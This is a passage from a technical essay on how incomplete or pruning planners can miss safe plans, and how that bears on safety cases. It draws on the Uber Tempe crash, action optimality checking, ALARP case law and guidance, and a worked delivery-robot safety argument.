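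Some of the errors arise only because the test is so strict. Where the safe regions for "climb" and "descend" meet at a single point, the network would have to switch between them at exactly that point, which an approximation can hardly do. Julian and colleagues propose testing only situations in which at least two advisories are safe. This would remove many false alarms but also exclude the situations with only one safe option, where a miss matters most.

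Results for whole encounters also vary by system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified that the networks for two simplified systems were safe, while *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that an early network version of the system for uncrewed aircraft was not.

### The Tempe crash

Sometimes a system misses a safe option because its designers have ruled it out. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while a human operator supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

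The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 43 miles per hour.

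Several design decisions then restricted its response:

- It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking only gradually, by 5 metres per second squared each second.
- If avoiding a collision required more than this, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and expected the operator to take over in a real emergency.
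- If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.
- Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Tempe police determined that it could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. By a rough estimate from the NTSB's figures, braking that hard from 0.2 seconds after recognising the emergency would have slowed it to about 14 miles per hour by the point of impact, while braking immediately but within Uber's limits would have slowed it only to about 35.

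Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The vehicle avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had made testing on public roads riskier by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. Uber later enabled hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, phased out the one-second suppression, and kept Volvo's system on.

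To measure missed options in a case like this, an evaluator has to start from what the vehicle can physically do. If the evaluator considers only the actions the software allows, the crash counts as unavoidable during the last 1.2 seconds, and the statistics omit the options that the designers removed.

### Checking a single decision

The aircraft studies could use geometry to determine which advisories were safe. For general planning tasks, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues introduced *action optimality checking* in *Is This a Good Decision?* (2025), which determines whether some optimal plan from a given state begins with a given action. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so in theory it is as hard as planning itself.

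The obvious method is to run A\* twice, once from the current state and once from the state that the action leads to, and compare the costs. Their algorithm needs only one search:

1. It tags the state that the action leads to.
2. Every state that the search reaches from a tagged state inherits the tag, as long as no cheaper path to it exists.
3. When two states have the same *f*-value, the search takes the tagged one first.
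4. If the first goal state it takes off the list has a tag, the action begins an optimal plan. Otherwise it doesn't.

The search can also stop before it reaches the goal if all the states on the list have tags, or if none do.

Eisenhut and colleagues tested the method on 3,178 decisions from planning competition tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. With three heuristics, it settled 1,640, 1,648 and 1,616 of them, or about half. With one heuristic, it settled 106 decisions in under a tenth of a second where A\*, searching for an optimal plan, took at least a minute or failed. The researchers chose the actions at random, so the results don't give an error rate for any planner.

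The method can also check safety if the task uses risk as its cost. For the delivery robot, the first leg of route A begins the lowest-cost plan but not the safest one, because route D has no chance of harm. This check is stricter than a safety limit. If the limit were a 1 in 50 chance of harm, route A would be acceptable, but the check would still reject it because D is safer. To find out only whether the robot broke the limit, an evaluator has to ask whether any plan within the limit begins with the chosen action.

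When an action can have several outcomes, the definition of safety must cover all of them. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a state as safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there. A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. This definition comes from the testing method in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues), which follows a policy's path to a failure to find the decision that made the failure possible. That decision may come long before the failure, as when a robot passes the last point where it could have stopped.

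An algorithm can find all the unsafe states by working backwards from the failures. It marks a state as unsafe once every action available there could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. Its running time is linear in the size of the state space, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states. Their own algorithm starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it reaches unsafe states. This is fast when a safe policy similar to the original exists.

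### Small tasks and large ones

On small tasks, an evaluator can compare an incomplete planner with an exhaustive one. The exhaustive planner determines which tasks have a plan that meets the safety limit. The evaluator then runs the incomplete planner on those tasks with the same limit and counts how often it fails to return such a plan. If it succeeds on all of 300 such tasks chosen at random, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the planner's miss rate on tasks of that kind is below 1 percent.

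This result may not hold for larger tasks. A beam search that keeps 100 states per layer discards nothing on a task whose layers never exceed 100 states, so it can't miss a safe plan there. On a task with a million states per layer, it keeps only one state in 10,000.

Longer plans also give the planner more chances to lose the safe options. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of discarding the last safe continuation. The planner then still has a safe plan in 90 percent of cases after 10 steps, but in only 37 percent after 100. Proposals can also get worse as the problem grows, as they did in experiments by Wang, He and Kantaros when one model had to plan for more robots.

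The tasks an evaluator can check are likely to be the easier ones. Eisenhut and colleagues suggest using their method on smaller tasks, where checking is feasible. Their method left half of the decisions unsettled, and these may well include the ones where planners make the most mistakes.

Measuring the miss rate at several task sizes would at least show whether it rises with size. An evaluator can also build large tasks around a known safe plan, so that any failure to find a safe plan is certainly a miss, but the planted plan may be easier or harder to find than those in real tasks. On existing large tasks, a miss is proven when another method finds a safe plan and the system does not. If the other method also fails, a safe plan may still exist, so the resulting count is only a minimum. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, describe designing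 tests that reliably identify a policy's bad decisions as a major challenge.

### Why pruning may remove safe plans first

Suppose a task has five safe plans, and each has a 20 percent chance of surviving the planner's pruning, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Now suppose the planner prunes long plans more often and the safe ones tend to be long, so that each has only a 5 percent chance of surviving. The chance that none survives rises to 0.95⁵, or 77 percent.

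Safe plans often need extra steps, such as waiting for a forklift to pass, taking a detour or checking a sensor. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives an example from a robot whose plans came from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The experiments recorded 333 hazardous actions in planner calls with faults. In 325 of these cases, even without the fault, the planner had proposed a shorter plan that left out the sensing step needed for safety before an irreversible action.

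The planner's overall pruning rate wouldn't reveal this bias. If the task has 1,000 plans, including the five safe ones, and each of the others has a 20 percent chance of surviving, the planner keeps an average of 200 plans without the bias and 199 with it.

Assuming that safe plans are lost independently is also optimistic. If all five safe plans begin by waiting for the forklift, pruning that first step removes all of them. If the step has a 20 percent chance of surviving and nothing else is pruned, the planner has no safe plan left 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent under independence.

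The bias can also favor safe plans. They may survive more often than others if the planner penalizes harm or if its heuristic steers it away from narrow gaps. If each had a 50 percent chance of surviving, all five would disappear only 3 percent of the time. An evaluator can measure the survival rate of safe plans separately on tasks small enough to list every plan.

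## Do these guarantees support a safety case if the missing plans are the safe ones?

Even if pruning tends to remove safe plans first, a safety case for the planner may still succeed. It depends on which of two claims the safety case has to support:

- The *absolute claim* is that every plan the robot executes meets the safety constraint.
- The *comparative claim* is that nobody passed over a reasonably practicable safer option.

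Suppose the delivery robot's operator rules out only routes with more than a 1 in 50 chance of harm. All four routes meet this constraint. If the planner has pruned D, the harmless route, and the robot takes A, which has a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the absolute claim is true. The comparative claim is false unless it would be unreasonable to accept D's extra time to avoid that risk.

A stricter constraint narrows the gap between the claims but doesn't close it. If the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per trip, a route exactly at the limit passes even if an equally fast, harmless route exists. Over 1,000 such trips, the chance of at least one harmful trip is 63 percent.

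### The argument for the absolute claim

The absolute claim rests on three things:

1. **A sound check.** The monitor accepts a plan only if the plan meets the constraint under the monitor's model.
2. **A safe fallback.** In every state the robot reaches, it has a fallback that also meets the constraint.
3. **A valid model and constraint.** The model covers everything relevant that the robot and its surroundings can do, and anything that meets the constraint is acceptably safe in reality.

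The robot executes only fallbacks and plans that passed the check, so everything it executes meets the constraint. Fail-safe planning can ensure that the fallback is safe. The guarantee holds for any planner, even one that prunes every safe plan or takes all its proposals from a language model.

Missing plans then reduce availability without reducing safety. In the earlier evaluation, an acceptable route existed on 800 of 1,000 trips, and the planner missed it on 40. A sound monitor would keep the robot at the depot on those 40 trips and on the 200 that had no acceptable route. The operator would lose 40 deliveries, but the robot would never take an unacceptable route. That would still be true if the planner missed 400 routes, though it would be far less useful.

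The model and the constraint are the hardest parts to justify. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, call defining the right constraints one of the biggest challenges of runtime monitoring. They recommend a monitor that is independent of the components it checks, although it may use the same inputs. Shared inputs can undermine that independence. If the planner and the monitor share a map that is missing a forklift lane, the planner may propose a path across the lane and the monitor will approve it.

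The constraint can also be too narrow. If the parcel contains urgent medicine, leaving it at the depot may harm a patient, and a constraint about collisions doesn't cover that harm. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar case in which an automatic insulin pump keeps its rate unchanged while the patient's blood sugar rises. In such cases lost availability is itself a safety problem, so the missing plans matter again.

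### When no safe fallback exists

The safety argument fails without a safe fallback, and stopping is not always safe. Hawkins and colleagues list "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard for a robot that meets an object in its path. They also describe a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there and risks being hit from behind.

Suppose the delivery robot can't wait at the depot and has to stop somewhere busy, which harms someone once in every 100 stops. With 240 stops in 1,000 trips, the expected number of harmful stops is 2.4, of which 0.4 come from the 40 trips on which the planner missed an acceptable route. The 1 in 100 risk at each stop also exceeds the operator's limit of 1 in 1,000, so the absolute claim is false. A planner that missed nothing would reduce the expected number to 2, but the claim would still be false because the robot would still have to stop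 on the other 200 trips.

The operator can restore the safety argument by keeping the robot out of states where it has no safe fallback. Otherwise, someone has to prove that the planner will return an acceptable plan in every such state before the deadline. Completeness then becomes a safety requirement, and an incomplete planner can't be shown to meet it without further evidence. A 95 percent coverage guarantee isn't enough, because it could leave an average of 1 in 20 such states without an acceptable plan.

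### ALARP and the search for safer options

The comparative claim has a legal form in Britain, where employers and others with safety duties must reduce many risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces these duties and has explained them in guidelines for its inspectors.

The test comes from *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. He may leave out a safety measure only if the two are in "gross disproportion", meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

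HSE draws several consequences from this test:

- If several options pass, the duty-holder should implement the one with the lowest remaining risk. HSE can't accept a less protective option because it is much cheaper.
- The duty-holder's ability to pay is irrelevant.
- The greater the risk, the more the duty-holder should spend on reducing it. HSE has no formula for how much is too much.
- Duty-holders need to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

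In most cases, inspectors compare what a duty-holder does with established good practice. A new kind of planner may have no good practice to compare with, in which case the duty-holder has to weigh the options explicitly.

HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* describes how to do this. The duty-holder starts with the safest practicable option and, if adopting it is not reasonably practicable, moves to the next safest, and so on. The delivery robot's operator therefore starts with D, and may consider A and B only after showing that D's extra time is grossly disproportionate to the harm D avoids.

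If the planner has pruned D, the same procedure starts with only A and B. The operator picks A because it is faster, and the record looks flawless. HSE imposes no explicit general duty to record the options considered, but finds it hard to see how anyone could demonstrate ALARP without referring to the discarded ones. An incomplete planner may discard options that nobody has seen.

These guidelines date from 2001, with minor updates in 2003. HSE is reviewing them and now classes them as historical. The test itself comes from case law, and the courts decide whether a duty-holder has met it.

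### Does the duty cover design or each decision?

HSE wrote its guidance for people who choose equipment and procedures. The guidance doesn't cover machines that choose among options thousands of times a day, so applying it to a planner requires inference, and three answers are plausible.

One possibility is that the duty covers only design. Bampton (2025) includes a statement that the owner has to make the computation before the accident, which suggests a judgement made in advance. HSE counts the mode of operation and the safe operating limits as part of design, so design would include the choice of planner, its beam width and its time limit. HSE also tells duty-holders to consider the full picture and not to assess risk in a "slice of time".

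*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) follows this approach. It presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond for spent fuel. The case relies on "optioneering", which means selecting the best of several alternatives. It compares equipment and safeguards, not the individual paths the robot might take.

For example, they describe two ways to prevent collisions. One surrounds the robot with whiskers that cut the power to its propellers on contact. The other uses formally verified rules to steer around obstacles, and the robot could stop completely by default if the rules respond too slowly. Autonomy and Verification's *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate* gives figures for both. It assumes up to four dangerous failures a year without protection. The whiskers reduce this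 to 0.0004 a year, and the verified rules to 0.0012. On these assumptions, the whiskers leave a third as many dangerous failures as the rules, even though they are cruder and can't steer the robot around obstacles.

One argument for applying the duty to each decision is that individual decisions create the risk. The robot endangers someone when it takes route A although it could have taken D, and that choice comes before any accident, even if only by a second. If a human dispatcher sent a driver down a dangerous road despite knowing a harmless one, good office procedures would be a weak excuse, and handing the choice to a planner shouldn't lower the standard. HSE also requires duty-holders to consider individual locations, since a measure that costs too much to apply everywhere may be practicable where the risk is especially high or the cost is low. Similarly, an exhaustive search may be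 practicable for the most dangerous trips even if it is impractical to run one for every trip.

Designers build incomplete planners because a planner can't compare all the options within a deadline. A duty that applies to each decision can therefore require only what is practicable in the time available, which the designer sets.

This suggests that the owner has to both choose a design that finds safer options wherever practicable and revise the design after finding missed options in the logs. That approach fits the guidance best, because HSE expects duty-holders to keep good practice under review and recognises that new technology can make a higher standard practicable. The safety case therefore also needs evidence from operation. Hawkins and colleagues cover only work before deployment, so an operator who follows their process would have to add this evidence.

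Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips a year and misses a safer route on 5 percent of them, and each miss adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury. The misses would then cause an average of one injury every two years. A second search that finds all the missing routes in two seconds per trip would take less than six hours of robot time a year, which is not grossly disproportionate to the injuries it would prevent. If the second search took an hour per trip, it would take 10,000 hours a year for the same benefit, and the operator would have a reasonable argument for leaving it out.

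### Can a cost bound support the comparative claim?

A suboptimality bound compares the returned plan with the best one, but whether that is enough to support the comparative claim depends on what counts as cost.

Suppose the planner's cost measures harm alone, and its bound covers the whole plan space. Let *p* be the chance of harm on the returned plan and *p*\* the lowest possible chance. With the logarithmic costs from the section on certificates, the bound gives

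−ln(1 − *p*) ≤ −*w* × ln(1 − *p*\*), so 1 − *p* ≥ (1 − *p*\*)^*w* ≥ 1 − *w* × *p*\*.

The chance of harm is therefore at most *w* times the minimum. With D in the plan space, the minimum is zero, so the planner must return a harmless route whatever *w* is. If the planner has pruned D, the bound applies only to the retained space, where the minimum is 1 in 100. The chance of harm can then be as high as 1.5 in 100 when *w* is 1.5.

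Even a bound that covers the whole plan space does not establish the comparative claim. Suppose two routes take equally long, and their chances of harm are 2 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000. With *w* = 1.5, the planner may still return the more dangerous one. With *w* = 1, it must return the safest route, even when ALARP does not require it. For example, it would choose D over A even if D took a week.

Designers often combine time and harm into one cost. Suppose the route costs in the earlier example are times in minutes, and the combined cost is that time plus 1,000 times the chance of harm.

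| Route | Time | Chance of harm | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 in 100 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 1 in 50 | 32 |
| D | 13 | none | 13 |

D has the lowest combined cost. With *w* = 1.1, the planner may return any route that costs up to 14.3, which includes A. The search covers the whole plan space and the bound is correct, yet the bound certifies a route with a 1 in 100 chance of harm when a harmless one is available.

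The weight of 1,000 means that avoiding one harmful trip is worth 1,000 minutes. Switching from A to D takes 9 extra minutes and brings a benefit worth 10 minutes at this rate. The sacrifice is smaller than the benefit, so it isn't grossly disproportionate, and ALARP would require D.

The problem is that time saved makes room for harm. Let *t* be the time of the returned plan, *r* its chance of harm and *K* the weight. If the best plan takes time *t*\* and has a chance of harm *r*\*, the bound implies only that

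*r* ≤ *w* × *r*\* + (*w* × *t*\* − *t*)/*K*.

For a 4-minute route in the example, this allows a chance of harm of up to 1.03 in 100. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the designer would have to raise the weight from 1,000 to 10,300.

An exact optimum does better. If the returned plan has the lowest combined cost in the whole plan space, then any safer plan, with time *t*′ and chance of harm *r*′, satisfies

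*t*′ − *t* ≥ *K* × (*r* − *r*′).

In words, every safer plan takes at least *K* extra minutes per harmful trip avoided. If the designer sets *K* at the point where the sacrifice becomes grossly disproportionate, this is the comparative claim, so a lower-bound certificate for the combined cost can support it even if an incomplete planner found the plan.

A single *K* is only an approximation, because HSE believes that the acceptable disproportion should increase with the risk. Money and trouble also count as sacrifice, and the designer would have to convert them into minutes.

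### What current guidance requires

The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, which reached version 1.1 in July 2026, requires developers to analyse each point where the system makes a decision. For a robot that detects an object in its path, the guidance lists four options: continue, continue more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. The analyst combines each option with what is actually in the path and what the robot has detected there, then determines whether the outcome is hazardous. If the robot has correctly detected an object, the guidance classes only changing path as safe.

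This analysis could expose a missing plan, but only if the analyst lists options that the planner can't return. Hawkins and colleagues tell analysts to list the decisions that the system could select. If the planner always prunes "change path", an analyst who takes that instruction literally will leave the option out. As with the Tempe crash, the list should start from what the robot can physically do. The analyst can then mark the options that the planner can't return.

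SACE's format for recording hazards can describe the gap. Each hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. An analyst could write: "The robot is delivering a parcel, a route within the risk limit is open, and the robot takes a route above the limit." SACE then requires a check that the analysis identified all hazardous scenarios and covered all relevant decision points, for example through an independent review or simulation.

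Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to other guidance. To show how hard it is to define, they cite a British consultation on self-driving cars, which offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. All three compare the car with human drivers, so a car could meet any of them and still regularly overlook a safer manoeuvre.

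The Adelard templates deal with alternatives more directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them at the consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, as safety case outlines for autonomous systems that use machine learning. To demonstrate ALARP, the developer has to identify all potential controls (measures that reduce a risk) and then assess which are practicable. A basic test of completeness is whether someone has considered controls for every identified cause of harm.

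Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to claim with certainty except in trivial cases. They recommend supporting evidence such as reviews by qualified people and coverage of hazards from earlier systems. For a planner, the equivalent would be to list "the search discards safe routes" as a cause of harm and to consider controls such as a wider beam, a second search or a certificate.

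UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a claim-based safety case covering the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*). It also includes guidance on autonomy functions, verification and safety culture. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with approaches that set high-level objectives without describing exactly how to show that they have been met. A developer could include both the absolute and the comparative claim in such a safety case, but would have to justify the choice of evidence for each.

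The weight of 1,000 used to trade time against harm also needs to be justified. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose using SACE for system safety and adding an ethical argument above it. That argument must explain how trade-offs between safety and other values are acceptable to the people they affect, or to their representatives. For the delivery robot, the operator gains the minutes that route A saves, while people along the route bear the risk. Choosing the weight is therefore partly an ethical decision, and the operator shouldn't make it alone.

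### The critique of frontier AI safety cases

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have begun to adopt safety cases too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases in the AI alignment literature mostly justify deployment after the fact, by citing tests of the finished system that found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, by contrast, engineers make a system safe to deploy through decisions that reduce risk throughout development, and testing is only one step.

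Feakins and colleagues call for the traditional sequence, in which developers first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risks they can't eliminate, and finally document the remaining risks and who accepts them. ALARP helps determine when they may stop reducing risk. For the delivery robot, the operator could close route A, then fix the pruning so that it keeps routes with extra waiting steps, and finally record how often the planner still misses a safer route.

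The critique applies more to the comparative claim than to the absolute one. If a verified monitor checks every plan and a safe fallback always exists, the absolute claim holds no matter how the planner was developed. But testing the finished planner can't establish the comparative claim. If a developer ran it on 10,000 tasks and saw no unsafe plan, the developer still wouldn't know whether it had missed safer plans or whether a better design was practicable.

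ALARP also has limits when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate, so developers could never justify ending the search for a safer option. To use the test, someone has to put a finite value on the harm.

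### A worked argument for the delivery robot

An incomplete planner makes it hard to argue ALARP the way the nuclear safety case does. Autonomy and Verification bases that case's ALARP claim on optioneering studies that considered all solutions, as far as was reasonably practicable, and found any further measures disproportionately expensive. The delivery robot's operator knows that the planner did not consider all routes and, to be honest, has to state this in the safety case as a defeater.

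Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *rebutting* defeaters from *undercutting* ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a log of trips on which a safer route was available. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as knowing that the planner discards long routes. They add that evidence may reduce a defeater's impact without eliminating it, and that developers sometimes have to change the claim to one they can support.

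In this invented example, the monitor limits the chance of injury to 1 in 1,000, and the robot can wait safely at the depot. The operator counts one injury avoided as worth 5,000 hours of delay, a figure that already allows for gross disproportion. Before each departure, a second program spends ten seconds trying to certify that no route in the full model has a lower combined total of delay and injury risk, weighted at that rate, than the planned one.

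| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The operator has taken all reasonably practicable steps to find safer routes. |
| Defeater | The beam search tends to discard long routes, and safe routes are often long. A practicable safer route may exist that the planner can't return. |
| Evidence from each trip | A certificate for the combined cost, checked against the full route model. |
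| Evidence from a sample | A complete search, run overnight, of randomly chosen trips that had no certificate. |
| Remaining doubt | Trips without a certificate, routes missing from the model, and the choice of exchange rate. |

Suppose that in 1,000 trips, the second program certifies the planner's route 700 times. On another 20 trips, it finds and certifies a better route, which the robot takes. On the remaining 280, it runs out of time. The certificates resolve the defeater for only 720 of the 1,000 trips.

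Completing the search would delay each of the 280 trips by an hour. The absolute claim limits how much safer routes could achieve. Every route the robot takes has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, so replacing all 280 with harmless ones would prevent at most 0.28 injuries on average. If preventing one injury is worth 5,000 hours of delay, that benefit is worth up to 1,400 hours. This is more than the 280 hours of delay, so the operator can't yet rule out the longer search.

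Suppose the overnight sample, a complete search of 60 trips chosen at random from the 280, finds no practicable safer route. The operator can then be 95 percent confident that such routes exist on fewer than 5 percent of the 280 trips. This reduces the possible benefit from 1,400 hours to 70, well below the 280 hours the longer search would take. The operator may then leave out the longer search and document the reason.

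The result is the same if the duty applies to each decision. Before any of these trips, the expected benefit of another hour of searching is at most 5 percent of 5 hours, or 15 minutes.

A reviewer could still object that the average hides a dangerous group of trips. If only 10 of the 60 sampled trips crossed the loading bay, the operator can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 26 percent of such trips have a practicable safer route. The expected benefit of an extra hour's search could then be as high as 1.3 hours per trip, which is more than the hour it takes. For those trips, the operator has to run the longer search, collect a larger sample or close the loading bay to the robot.

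Up to 14 of the 280 trips without a certificate may still have had a practicable safer route, and future trips may differ from the sample. Neither the certificates nor the complete searches can reveal a safe route that is missing from the model, such as one that uses the freight lift. The figure of 5,000 hours is a judgement that a regulator or court may reject. If the true figure were 25,000, the possible benefit would be 350 hours instead of 70, and the operator would have to run the longer search on all 280 trips or collect more evidence.
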